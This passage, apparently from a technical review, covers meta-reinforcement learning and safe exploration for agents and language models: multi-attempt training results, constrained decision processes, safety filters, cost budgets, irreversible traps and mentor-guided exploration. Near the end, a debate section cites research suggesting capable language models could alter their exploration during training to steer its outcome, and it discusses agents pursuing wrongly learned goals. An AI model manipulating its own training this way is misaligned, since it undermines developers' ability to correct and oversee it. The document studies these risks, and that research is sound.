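| Sokoban | Single attempt | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | Across attempts | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | Single attempt | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper | Across attempts | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| WebShop | Single attempt | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| WebShop | Across attempts | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

The agents trained on single attempts gained at most about 3 points from two more tries, while those trained across attempts gained between 13 and 30. In MineSweeper and WebShop, however, the agents trained across attempts failed more often on the first try, so single-attempt training is the better choice in both tasks if only the first attempt matters.

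The whole Sokoban board is visible from the start, so the agent can't have improved there by uncovering hidden facts. It more likely learned to correct a failed plan. Success on repeated attempts therefore isn't always evidence that an agent explored to gain information.

Training across attempts also helped agents with unfamiliar tasks. Jiang and colleagues left two kinds of household task in ALFWorld out of training. Agents trained across attempts succeeded on 81.0% of tasks that involve cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. On tasks that involve moving two objects, the rates were 50.2% and 36.0%.

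*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* provides a harder test of transfer. The researchers trained ORBIT on five games, including Wordle and Blackjack, and tested it on two it had never played, mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind. ORBIT's reward was the number of successes in three attempts. On the third attempt, the 8-billion-parameter version solved 55% of mazes and 59% of Mastermind games. The same model trained on single attempts solved 45% and 21%, and the untrained model solved 22% and 27%. A 14-billion-parameter version matched GPT-5.2, a much stronger general model, in average score across the two tasks.

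After a failed first attempt, ORBIT visited 4.69 new states on average in the second. A model trained on single attempts with ordinary reinforcement learning visited 4.11, and the untrained model visited 1.64, so most of the increase in exploration came with ordinary reinforcement learning. Larger versions of ORBIT improved mainly on the third attempt, and the largest sometimes did worse on the first. The researchers suggest that larger models use the first attempt to gather information, but they didn't measure exploration separately for each size.

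All these trials were short. The researchers allowed ORBIT only three attempts because its context held 32,768 tokens. The results therefore don't show how such agents would explore over dozens of attempts.

### Search attempts that return no reward

In the tasks so far, the agent learns whether an attempt succeeded, but a research assistant that answers a question usually doesn't. Xiao and colleagues designed MR-Search for this situation. In one attempt, the model reasons, sends queries to a search engine, reads the documents and gives an answer. The model then receives a prompt to reflect and search again, with the earlier attempts still in its context. Several attempts at the same question form one trial.

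During training, a program compares each answer with the correct one but doesn't show the model the result. In RL², by contrast, the last reward is one of the network's inputs. A bandit agent needs that input because nothing else reveals how good an arm is. In a search task, the documents contain evidence, so the model can learn to check its own answer. In one case, the model first answered that a government department was established in 2015, then searched again and corrected the year to 2002.

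The program runs five trials on the same question and compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same-numbered attempt in the other four trials. It then credits each attempt with its own result and those of all later attempts.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, MR-Search answered 46.0% of questions correctly on average over seven test sets, compared with 42.1% for Search-R1, a method that trains on single attempts. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 41.4% and 34.7%. Search-R1 gained little when the researchers gave it the same reflection prompt and extra attempts, whereas MR-Search kept improving when given more than the three attempts it had trained on.

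When Xiao and colleagues removed the credit for later attempts, the larger model's average fell from 46.0% to 43.8%. That is still slightly above Search-R1, so part of the benefit comes from practising revision rather than from an incentive to explore.

They also tested masked accounting, which masks the first two attempts and counts the last two. On ASearcher, a set of questions that need long searches, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 43.2%, a small gain of about 27 more correct answers out of roughly 1,400. Accuracy fell by 0.3 to 4.2 points on each of the other seven sets. Masking seems worthwhile only when the early attempts can discover something that a single good search would miss. On easier questions, it discards a useful training signal because the model no longer gets credit for answering correctly right away.

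### Finding, summarising and using evidence

An agent that keeps choosing badly may have failed to gather evidence, to summarise it or to act on the summary. In bandits, researchers can rule out the second cause by supplying the summary, as Chen and colleagues did. Their smaller model received correct counts and averages and still abandoned good arms, so poor record-keeping wasn't to blame. (Rentschler and Roberts's tests with shorter contexts can't make this distinction, because a model that loses its record can neither summarise nor use it.)

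In longer tasks, summarising earlier attempts does seem to be difficult. Jiang and colleagues trained separate agents with different records of those attempts. The agent given only transcripts solved 34.8% of Sokoban puzzles within three attempts. The agent given only its own written reflections solved 56.4%, and the agent given both solved 55.9%. The reflections were based on the transcripts, so they added no new observations, but they were shorter and already stated the lesson.

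*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where a model identified a useful pattern but didn't act on it. Each sequence has ten related tasks that share a hidden regularity, rather than ten attempts at the same task. In one sequence, the model had to guess numbers from a range of about 10,000, but the answers always lay between 1,400 and 2,400. By the tenth task, Gemini 2.5 Flash had correctly noted that all earlier answers fell between 1,461 and 2,278, yet its first guess was still 5,365, the middle of the full range. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also often started each task from scratch, though stronger models have since replaced all three.

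Mittal and colleagues measured exploration and exploitation separately by having one agent play the first few tasks and then giving its record to another agent, which played the rest. If replacing the first agent raises the score on the later tasks, the new agent gathered better evidence, whereas a gain from replacing the second means the new agent made better use of the same evidence.

They applied this test to two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, one trained on whole sequences and one trained on single tasks. In number guessing, using the sequence-trained agent for the first part raised the later score by 0.7% to 17.4%, and using it for the second part raised the score by 13.0% to 30.1%. Training on sequences therefore improved both skills, but mainly the use of evidence. This is unsurprising, because any agent that finds the number in this game has also found the clue. The balance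 differed in other games, so a higher total score alone doesn't show that training taught a model to explore.

### Risk and negative rewards

None of these experiments measures risk preference. Chen and colleagues counted how often agents abandoned the best arm, which measures a policy's results but doesn't show whether the agent would accept a lower average reward for a surer payoff. The first-attempt failures in MineSweeper don't show this either, because the agent had two more attempts and failing had no penalty beyond the missed reward. The test described earlier, with known odds and a single pull, would be easy to run on a language model, since the prompt can state the odds in words. Comparing the model's answers before and after training on repeated attempts would show whether the training changed its attitude to risk.

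The closest result comes from a test of how models respond to losses. Austin and colleagues forced a model's first pull, set its payoff to a value between −2 and 2, and recorded whether the model then switched arms. Qwen and OLMo switched much more often after a negative payoff than after a positive one. Gemini did so only in the clothing task. The size of the payoff had no consistent effect on switching.

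A Bayes-optimal agent wouldn't behave this way merely because a reward is negative. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward in the two-arm example, the known arm gives −0.5 and the unknown arm gives 0 or −1. The best policy doesn't change, but a model that treats any negative number as a reason to switch would become more likely to try the unknown arm. Designers who express damage as negative rewards could therefore encourage the exploration they want to prevent.

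## Limiting harm while the agent adapts

Instead of subtracting damage from the reward, designers can record it as a separate number, the cost, and limit how much of it the agent may cause. To see the difference in the two-arm bandit, suppose that a bad arm pays 0, as in the original version, but that pulling it also does one unit of harm. An agent that tries the unknown arm once does harm in 70% of tasks. Over n pulls, the try adds 0.15(n − 1) − 0.2 to its expected reward, so a penalty of λ per unit of harm deters it only if

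$$\lambda > \frac{0.15\,(n-1) - 0.2}{0.7}$$

The penalty has to exceed 1.6 for 10 pulls, 10.2 for 50 and 42.4 for 200. Designers have to recalculate it if they lengthen the trials or change the rewards or the mix of tasks. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, adds that the size of a penalty has no meaning on its own, because it only weighs quantities with different units against each other. In one example, finding a penalty that gave a classifier the required level of sparsity meant solving the problem seven times.

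A limit on harm doesn't depend on the length of the trial. If designers allow an average of 0.1 units of harm per trial, the agent can try the unknown arm in at most one trial in seven, however much reward it would gain by trying it more often. The table shows how often a reward-maximising agent tries the arm under four rules.

| Rule | 10 pulls | 50 pulls | 200 pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 10 per unit of harm | never | always | always |
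| Penalty of 20 per unit of harm | never | never | always |
| Average harm of at most 0.1 per trial | 1 trial in 7 | 1 trial in 7 | 1 trial in 7 |
| No harm in any trial | never | never | never |

### Constrained decision processes

Most research on safe reinforcement learning uses the third kind of rule. Its standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma_c^t c_t\right] \le d$$

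Here π is the policy, c_t is the cost at step t, γ_c is the discount factor for costs, and d is the limit on expected total cost.

No fixed penalty would make the bandit agent try the arm in exactly one trial in seven. The agent always tries the arm when λ is below its critical value and never tries it when λ is above. At the critical value, both choices score the same, so training does not favor that frequency over any other.

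*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in a simple patrol task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a central point. From the centre it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return. Choosing randomly between the available moves solves the task. But suppose the reward is 1 per step at the centre and w per step in a region. If w is below 1, the best policy returns to the centre after every visit and spends only half its time in the regions. If w is above 1, the best policy enters one region and stays there. If w is exactly 1, all policies earn the same reward.

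A common remedy is to adjust the penalty during training. The program raises λ, now called a Lagrange multiplier, while the average cost is above the limit, and lowers it while the cost is below. In the bandit, λ would hover around its critical value, and the agent would switch between always and never trying the arm. If designers stop the adjustment and deploy the latest policy, the agent may always try the arm. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore give the policy the multiplier as an input and keep updating the multiplier after deployment. They proved that such an agent meets its requirements in the long run and earns close to the best possible reward. Their guarantee covers long-run averages, so it doesn't rule out harm in early attempts.

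### Limits that apply in every state

A limit on average harm also doesn't control where the harm occurs. An agent can meet a limit of 0.1 by doing harm in a random tenth of its trials, or by doing harm every time it faces one kind of task that makes up a tenth of the total. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) criticizes constrained decision processes for this reason, since they average over starting states and can therefore leave some of them unsafe.

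*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) surveys methods with a stricter requirement, under which the cost must stay within its limit at every step. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes one intermediate version, a limit on total cost that must hold with probability 1, rather than on average, even during training.

In the two-arm bandit, a rule against ever doing harm prevents the agent from trying the unknown arm. Over 200 pulls, the agent then earns 100 points, which is 29.65 fewer than the 129.65 it would earn on average by trying the arm once. If the rule instead limited average harm to 0.1, the agent could recover about 4.2 of those 29.65 points.

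### Safety values that depend on beliefs

Strict rules are especially restrictive for a meta-trained agent because it starts each task without knowing what is dangerous. In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan deal with this by making safety depend on what the agent has learned so far. They combine the physical state x and the belief b about the task into one information state, s = (x, b). The safety value of an action a is the probability that the agent never enters an unsafe state if it takes a now and follows its policy afterwards. For the policy that makes this probability as high as possible, the value satisfies

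$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = g(s)\sum_o P(o \mid s,a)\,V_{\text{safe}}(s'_o), \qquad V_{\text{safe}}(s) = \max_a Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)$$

where g(s) is 1 if the current state is safe and 0 otherwise, o is a possible next observation, and s′_o combines the new physical state with the updated belief.

Suppose the bandit agent can also inspect the unknown arm. An inspection takes one turn, earns nothing and does no harm, but reveals whether the arm is good. At the start, pulling the unknown arm has a safety value of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, while inspecting it and pulling the known arm both have a value of 1. If the inspection reveals a good arm, the safety value of pulling it rises to 1. With 200 turns, an agent that inspects first and then takes the better arm earns 129.35 on average, only 0.3 less than one that tries the unknown arm without inspecting it. A safety constraint therefore reduces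 reward only slightly when the agent has a harmless way to get the same information, but reduces it much more when the agent doesn't.

This equation is a poor training target, however. If nothing in a task is dangerous, g is always 1, and the equation requires only that each safety value equal the next one. A network that gave every action a value of 0.4 would satisfy it just as well as one that correctly gave 1. Li and colleagues therefore add a discount factor, γ_s:

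$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = g(s)\left[(1-\gamma_s) + \gamma_s\sum_o P(o \mid s,a)\,V_{\text{safe}}(s'_o)\right]$$

With γ_s at 0.99, one update raises the mistaken value from 0.4 to 0.406, and repeated updates bring it to 1. The discounted value is the probability of staying safe if the episode has a 1 − γ_s chance of ending after each step. For any fixed policy, it approaches the original safety value as γ_s approaches 1.

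Discounting with a smaller γ_s can hide small risks that accumulate over many steps. An agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident at every step will eventually have one, so its undiscounted safety value is 0. With γ_s at 0.99, its discounted value is 0.91, because discounting treats the episode as having a 1% chance of ending at each step, and it usually ends before the accident.

### The safety filter

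Li and colleagues approximate the belief with an encoder network trained to summarise the history of the task. Their algorithm, ISDAC, then trains two policies on this summary. The task policy maximises reward, with a Lagrange multiplier that pushes its safety value above 1 − δ, where δ is a small tolerance. The safety policy maximises only the safety value.

The filter checks each action the task policy proposes before the agent takes it. If the action's estimated safety value is below 1 − δ, the filter replaces it with the safety policy's action. With δ at 0.1, the filter would replace a pull of the unknown arm with a harmless action. However, the filter doesn't check the replacement. If every available action is risky, it can only choose the one it estimates to be safest.

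The filter doesn't limit the total risk over a trial to δ either. Each safety value assumes the agent will act as safely as possible from the next step on, but the task policy may propose another risky action at that step. If δ is 0.05 and each proposed action carries a 5% chance of an accident, the filter allows all of them, and the chance of at least one accident over ten actions is about 40%.

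### Two speed-limit tests

Li and colleagues tested ISDAC in two experiments on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. In the first, the runner had to find out whether to run forwards or backwards. It earned more reward for running faster, but any speed above 6.0 was unsafe. The second experiment, with 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks, required the runner to match an unknown target speed between 0 and 3, with a speed limit of 1.5.

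The experiments compared ISDAC with PEARL, a standard meta-reinforcement learning method that also infers a summary of the task, and with a version of PEARL that used a Lagrange multiplier to limit expected cost. All results are averages over three training runs. PEARL earned high rewards but often broke the speed limits. Adding the multiplier reduced the number of unsafe steps, but not to near zero. ISDAC had almost no unsafe steps in either test, and its reward remained competitive.

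When the target speed was below 1.5, ISDAC performed about as well as PEARL. When the target was above 1.5, ISDAC stayed near the speed limit and lost reward. The reward falls by 1 for each unit of difference from the target, so any agent that obeys the limit loses at least 0.75 per step on average in those faster tasks.

These tests show that the filter works when the danger is known, but they hardly test how it uses beliefs. Each test had a single speed limit, and the runner's body didn't change between tasks. The agent had to discover which direction or speed brought reward, but not which states were unsafe. A harder test would vary the speed limit or how slippery the ground is, so that the same action was safe in some tasks and dangerous in others.

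The filter also runs during meta-training, but its safety network has to learn from experience what is unsafe, so it can't be expected to prevent violations early on. The published violation counts come from regular tests of the agent during meta-training, not from the training episodes.

### Starting from a policy that is safe in every task

Other methods adapt the policy in small steps and try to keep each version safe. Early guarantees of this kind covered only averages over tasks, so an agent could still do serious harm in one unusual task. For example, Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proved bounds on the average constraint violation across a series of tasks. The bounds are tighter when the tasks are more alike.

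Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, instead require the starting policy, or meta-policy, to meet the cost limit in every task of the distribution. Adaptation then changes the probability of each action according to

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(f(s,a) + \frac{A(s,a) - u\,A_c(s,a)}{\eta}\right)$$

Here f is the meta-policy's preference for action a in state s. A is how much more reward the action brings in the new task than the meta-policy does on average, and A_c is the same difference for cost. The program calculates the weight u for each task, and η controls how far the policy moves in one step. Under suitable settings, each new policy earns at least as much reward as the meta-policy and stays within the cost limit. Xu and Zhu call this property anytime safety.

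Their analysis also shows that strict safety weakens the reward guarantee. If designers allow no violations, the guarantee compares the agent's reward with that of the best policy that stays a certain margin below the cost limit. For a comparison with the best policy that can use the whole limit, they have to tolerate violations up to the size of that margin. The margin depends on the task distribution and is proportional to 1/(1 − γ)², so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it a hundred times as large, all else being equal.

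Xu and Zhu tested the method on six simulated tasks that involved running or avoiding collisions. For the runner and one of the collision tasks, they tracked the highest cost in any test task, which is a stricter measure than the average. They report that the method strictly complied with the limits, and that training was up to 70% faster and testing up to 50% faster. The safety guarantee covers the finished meta-policy and its adaptations, but not meta-training.

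### Mixing a safe policy with a better one

Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, point out that Xu and Zhu's guarantee for adaptation assumes the test task is known. Their own method drops this assumption. It trains the agent in a simulator, where constraint violations do no damage, and aims to prevent them in the real world.

In the simulator, the program samples many tasks and keeps a smaller reference set, chosen so that nearly any new task closely resembles one of its members. It computes a near-optimal policy for each reference task. It also computes one safe policy that meets the constraint in all of them with some margin, ξ. The method requires that such a policy exist for the whole family of tasks. Adaptation to a new task then works as follows:

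1. The agent starts with the safe policy.
2. The program picks the reference policy with the highest predicted reward as a candidate. At the start of each episode, the agent uses the candidate with a small probability α and the safe policy otherwise.
3. The program compares the average reward and cost with its predictions. If they differ too much, it discards the candidate and picks the next one.
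4. If they agree for long enough, it raises α until the agent uses the candidate almost all the time.

With a discount factor of 0.9, a margin of 1 and negligible estimation errors, α starts at 1/21, or about 5%. This is low enough that the mixture meets the constraint on average even if the candidate breaks it at every step.

Ni and Kamgarpour proved that, with high probability, every mixture the agent uses meets the constraint. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the number of real-world samples it needs is

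$$\frac{C}{\xi^2\,\varepsilon^2\,(1-\gamma)^5}$$

where ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best reward and C is the number of reference tasks needed to cover nearly all of the distribution. Halving the safety margin therefore makes adaptation at least four times as slow. They also proved that in the hardest cases no algorithm can do much better, so this slowness is a real cost of safety and not a weakness of their method. If the tasks vary widely in many respects, C becomes so large that training in the simulator helps little.

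Ni and Kamgarpour tested their method in a 7 by 7 gridworld where the agent's moves sometimes go wrong. The short route to the goal passes between unsafe cells, and a longer one follows the edge of the grid. The short route is best only when moves are reliable, but the agent doesn't know the error rate. On ten test tasks, their method and three others, including Xu and Zhu's, stayed within the cost limit. Ni and Kamgarpour's agent lost about half as much reward during adaptation as the best of the others.

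The agent could enter unsafe cells and still stay within the limit. Each entry cost 10, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, and the limit on expected cost was 1.5. An agent that entered an unsafe cell once, at step five, in a quarter of its episodes would have stayed within that limit. The mixture has the same weakness. Its constraint covers the average over both policies, so an individual episode with an untested candidate can still go badly wrong.

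### A cost budget for each episode

*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) applies constraints to agents that adapt through memory alone, as in RL². Its method, SCARED, gives the agent a cost budget B for each episode and provides the remaining budget as an input. If B is 10 and the agent has hit three obstacles at a cost of 1 each, this input is 7. Designers can therefore change how cautious the agent is by changing B, without retraining it.

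A separate Lagrange multiplier for each episode would require a fixed number of episodes and made training unstable. A single ordinary multiplier would continue to penalise costs in episodes that are already within budget. SCARED uses one multiplier but counts only the excess:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} G_k\right] - \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\{0,\; \mathbb{E}[C_k] - B\}$$

Here G_k and C_k are the total reward and cost of episode k. With a budget of 10, an episode with an expected cost of 4 adds nothing to the penalty, and one with an expected cost of 12 adds 2λ. The multiplier λ rises as long as the worst episode exceeds the budget. Moeini and colleagues proved that if training converges, it produces an optimal policy that meets every budget, but they didn't prove that it always converges. The multiplier starts at zero, so costs don't influence the agent at first, and it is likely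 to exceed the budget during training.

One test environment was a dark room of 9 by 9 cells, with 25 hidden obstacles and a hidden goal. The agent knew only its own position and learned where the obstacles were by hitting them. The obstacles and goals were mostly near the centre in training and mostly near the edges in testing. The other environments were continuous versions of this room and two speed-limit tasks with target speeds the agent hadn't trained on.

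In all of them, SCARED's reward rose and its costs fell from episode to episode. Agents with larger budgets earned more reward, and nearly all episodes stayed within budget. The evidence for transfer to new obstacle layouts is experimental, because the proof doesn't cover tasks that differ from those in training.

The falling costs also mean that the early episodes did the most harm. In the dark room, the agent had to risk this harm to gather information. With obstacles in 31% of cells, a strict filter would stop it from entering most cells it hadn't visited, and it might never find the goal. The budget permits some collisions but resets every episode, so a budget of 10 allows up to 500 steps onto obstacles over a 50-episode trial. That may be acceptable for a robot that bumps into furniture, but this kind of budget is unsuitable where a single collision is irreversible.

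Moeini and colleagues also tested Xu and Zhu's method on the speed-limit tasks, where it earned high rewards but didn't reduce violations, even though it could update its weights during the test. Li and colleagues left it out of their comparison because they couldn't get it to perform satisfactorily with the amount of experience they allowed. Both groups were testing a competitor's method, but the difference from the gridworld result may also come from the starting policy. In the gridworld, Ni and Kamgarpour could calculate a policy that was safe in every task by solving the task with the highest error rate, and they gave it to all four methods. For a simulated robot, the program has to learn such a policy, and if the starting policy isn't safe, the guarantee for its adaptations doesn't apply.

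## Using learned explorers where mistakes are costly

A meta-trained agent keeps exploring in the way that worked during training, even if mistakes do more harm in real use. In the variant of the two-arm bandit where a bad arm gives a reward of −10, an agent trained on 50 pulls starts with the unknown arm. If the real task allows only ten pulls, this policy earns −0.85 on average, compared with 5 for always taking the known arm. Masking the first pull's reward during training makes the mismatch worse, because the agent then tries the unknown arm however much it might lose. With two real pulls, it earns −6.05 on average, compared with 1 for the known arm.

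### When real tasks don't reset

Resets create a similar mismatch. Suppose a bad arm pays 0 and breaks the machine, but the training program repairs the machine before the next episode. With two episodes of ten pulls, the best policy takes the known arm nine times and tries the unknown arm on the tenth pull, because the repair comes next. It earns 11.3 on average, compared with 10 for never trying the unknown arm. If nobody repairs the machine in real use, the same policy earns 7.8 on average and leaves the machine broken in 70% of tasks.

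Large-scale meta-training relies on such resets. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained an agent called AdA in a simulated 3D world, on trials of one to six episodes. Some tasks contain irreversible steps. In Wrong Pair Disappears, objects can vanish when the agent combines the wrong two, but they return at the start of the next episode. A laboratory robot that explored the same way might use up its materials, though this is an inference, since the team tested AdA only in simulation. AdA also receives episode and time information, so it could in principle learn to act differently when it has only one attempt.

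In experiments, agents have done worse when they got fewer attempts than they trained for. *Improving Generalization in Meta-RL with Imaginary Tasks from Latent Dynamics Mixture* (2021) tested agents in a gridworld with goals in new places. Most agents spent the first episode checking where goals had been in training, and earned significantly less than in the last episode. An application that permits a single attempt would get only this first-episode performance. Lange and Sprekeler's agents also did worse with lifetimes they hadn't trained on.

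Some agents can handle tasks longer than those they trained on. *Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that trained for 50 steps with a partner and then performed stably for 500. Once such an agent has worked out how its partner behaves, it may only need to keep cooperating in the same way, whereas an agent in a maze with distant goals needs a different search plan for each lifetime.

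All these tests measured reward in harmless simulations. They show that a mismatch can make an agent less successful, but nobody seems to have measured how much damage a meta-trained agent does when it no longer has free attempts or resets.

### Agents that have learned not to explore

An agent that never explores avoids these dangers only while its usual option stays good. Lange and Sprekeler took an agent trained under conditions where always choosing the safe arm was the best policy and gave it tasks in which the uncertain arm was better. It still chose the safe arm every time. They didn't test what happens when a safe arm turns bad partway through a trial, and neither did Norman and Clune, whose RL² agents had learned to pull only the fixed arm. We can therefore only infer that such agents would keep pulling an arm that had turned bad.

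The closest test comes from Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small language models from scratch on millions of text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a key opens a chest 80% of the time, but in some games the key never works and a hammer does. If 5% of chests have changed in this way, the probability that the agent faces one after k failures with the key is

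$$\pi(k) = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^k}$$

This gives 21% after one failure and 57% after two. On the last attempt, the hammer works with probability π and the key with probability 0.8(1 − π), so switching to the hammer is better when π is above 44%.

Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer about as often as these probabilities suggest. Reinforcement learning made them more decisive. After one failure, they chose the hammer 10% of the time, down from 22%, and after two failures they chose it 77% of the time, up from 56%. But when the researchers made timely switching rare in the original puzzles, so that it occurred in at most 1 in 232 decisions after two failures, none of 90 runs learned to switch. Training instead reduced the small probability that the models assigned to the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

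An agent that fails to learn to switch could still learn with more training. The algorithm compares groups of attempts at the same puzzle, and the agent learns to switch only from groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins. Before training, the researchers calculated how many such groups to expect in a run. When they expected about 35, about half the runs learned to switch. In the case where no runs had learned, 15 of 20 did with four or eight times as much training. Designers could make a similar estimate for other agents, but the figure of 35 applies only to this game and training method.

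The altered chests were present from the start of each game, so the models had to abandon a habit from training but didn't have to notice a change midway. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) sets out what evidence of noticing such a change should include: a change in behaviour after the shift with fixed weights, a comparison of different kinds of memory, and cases where outdated context causes failure. It warns that written summaries are especially risky for language models, because advice can still sound authoritative after it has become wrong.

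A permanent rule of caution can have the same effect as a habit. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) gives an example in which an agent that always uses a pessimistic estimate can get stuck on the safe action, and its total loss then grows in proportion to time.

### First-Explore in a real kitchen

Norman and Clune warn that First-Explore could be unsafe because its explore policy doesn't avoid actions with negative rewards. A robot chef trying a new recipe in someone's home might endanger people or damage the kitchen. They note that this isn't a concern in safe environments such as simulators. For other settings, they propose, but don't test, adding a safety penalty so that the explore policy learns to improve later exploit episodes while avoiding danger. They suggest that the resulting agent could adapt more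 safely than one that starts ordinary reinforcement learning in a new kitchen, because it would already tend to avoid potentially dangerous actions.

The penalty would also require a different training rule. First-Explore imitates explore episodes that led to better exploit episodes, so the simplest change would be to discard any that did harm. That would change nothing in the two-arm bandit with a baseline of 0.5. The policy already doesn't imitate pulls of a bad arm, because no exploit pull in a task with a bad arm can beat the baseline. It would still imitate pulls of good arms, and it can't tell good arms from bad ones on the first pull.

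The program would instead have to subtract the average harm from the explore policy's score. Trying the unknown arm raises the reward from the next exploit pull by 0.15 on average. If pulling a bad arm does one unit of harm, a penalty above 0.15/0.7, or about 0.21 per unit, is enough to stop the explore policy from trying the unknown arm. To make exploring less short-sighted, the program could credit explore episodes equally for all later exploit episodes, but the necessary penalty would then grow in proportion to the number of later exploit episodes.

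### A debate about safe exploration

In 2019 and 2020, AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger, Rohin Shah and Alex Ray debated what safe exploration means. They used "episode" to mean the period over which training adds up rewards, which for a meta-learner is a whole trial.

Hubinger, using Shah's terms, distinguished exploration within an episode, which training rewards, from exploration across episodes, which designers have to add through random actions or bonuses. He argued that safe-exploration research is really about reducing how much this added exploration can conflict with earning reward in the current episode. Turning off random actions before deployment doesn't stop a meta-trained agent from exploring, because training has rewarded it for exploring within episodes.

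Hubinger also asked what a capable agent with its own learned goal would explore for. Suppose an agent has learned to look for a green arrow in mazes, when its designers wanted it to reach the end. In a larger maze, better exploration helps it find the arrow but gives it no reason to check whether the arrow was the right goal. Shah replied that an agent uncertain about its objective would have a reason to check. Hubinger agreed that the right uncertainty would solve the problem but doubted that designers could easily produce it. The argument shows that if an agent has a wrong goal of this kind, skill at exploring doesn't by itself correct it. Experiments in *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) suggest that sufficiently capable language models could change how they explore during training to influence its outcome.

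Shah objected mainly to Hubinger's terminology. In machine learning, "safe exploration" already meant that the agent makes no accidental mistakes, as when a self-driving car trains without a collision. Hubinger found this definition unclear, because a mistake by the agent's own standards is just a lack of skill. Shah answered that mistakes should be judged by the standards of an engineer outside the system. Hubinger's distinction survives this objection, but Shah's standard is a better test for deployment, because a collision does the same damage whether a random action or a learned policy caused it.

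Ray, who had worked on the Safety Gym safety tests, doubted that episode boundaries would last, since people learn without them. He expected the two kinds of exploration to merge once those boundaries were gone. Shah thought it would still matter whether training rewards a given exploratory act. If Ray's prediction is right, masked accounting loses its basis, because a continuous task has no early episodes whose results designers can ignore. Ray also questioned the sharp line between accidents and other outcomes, because a robot arm can avoid hitting the table and still wear out from rough movements.

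### Traps that no later reward can undo

Some mistakes leave an agent in a trap, a situation it can't get out of. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent has no way to know which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result without a further assumption. Researchers therefore assume that mistakes are recoverable, that the agent already knows enough to avoid disaster, or that it can ask for help.

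Average rewards can also hide the danger. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that the average over many restarts can differ from the outcome of one long run. Suppose an action multiplies an agent's resources by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Average resources across many runs grow by 5% per step, but in a run with equal numbers of both outcomes, the agent's resources shrink by 10% every two steps.

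In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that asymptotic optimality, a common goal for learning algorithms, is incompatible with safety. An asymptotically optimal agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it is, in any environment that a computer could simulate. Suppose such an agent stops trying some sequence of actions. One of the possible environments has behaved exactly like the real one so far, but would give maximal reward forever if the agent tried the sequence once more. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it must keep trying every sequence, including dangerous ones.

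If each dangerous try has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving m tries is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

If each try has a 1% chance of destroying the agent (ε = 0.01), the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. It avoids eventual destruction only if it loses the ability to destroy itself, a condition Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. The proof assumes that no course of action in the real environment leads to near-maximal reward forever.

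A meta-trained agent won't necessarily explore until it destroys itself. Standard meta-training tends towards Bayes-optimal behaviour, and Cohen and colleagues show that a Bayes-optimal agent may stop exploring when further tries no longer seem worthwhile. Whether a meta-trained agent stops in time depends on its training tasks, because tasks without traps give it no reason to expect one.

### Exploring under a mentor

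Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a trusted mentor, such as a pilot or surgeon. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. When it keeps control, it maximises expected reward according to its current beliefs. They prove that the probability of Mentee handing over control falls to zero and that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor.

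One experiment tested Mentee in a 10 by 10 gridworld where each cell had a 20% chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. The guarantee doesn't cover safety when Mentee acts on its own, so it could still enter a trap by generalising wrongly from what it has seen.

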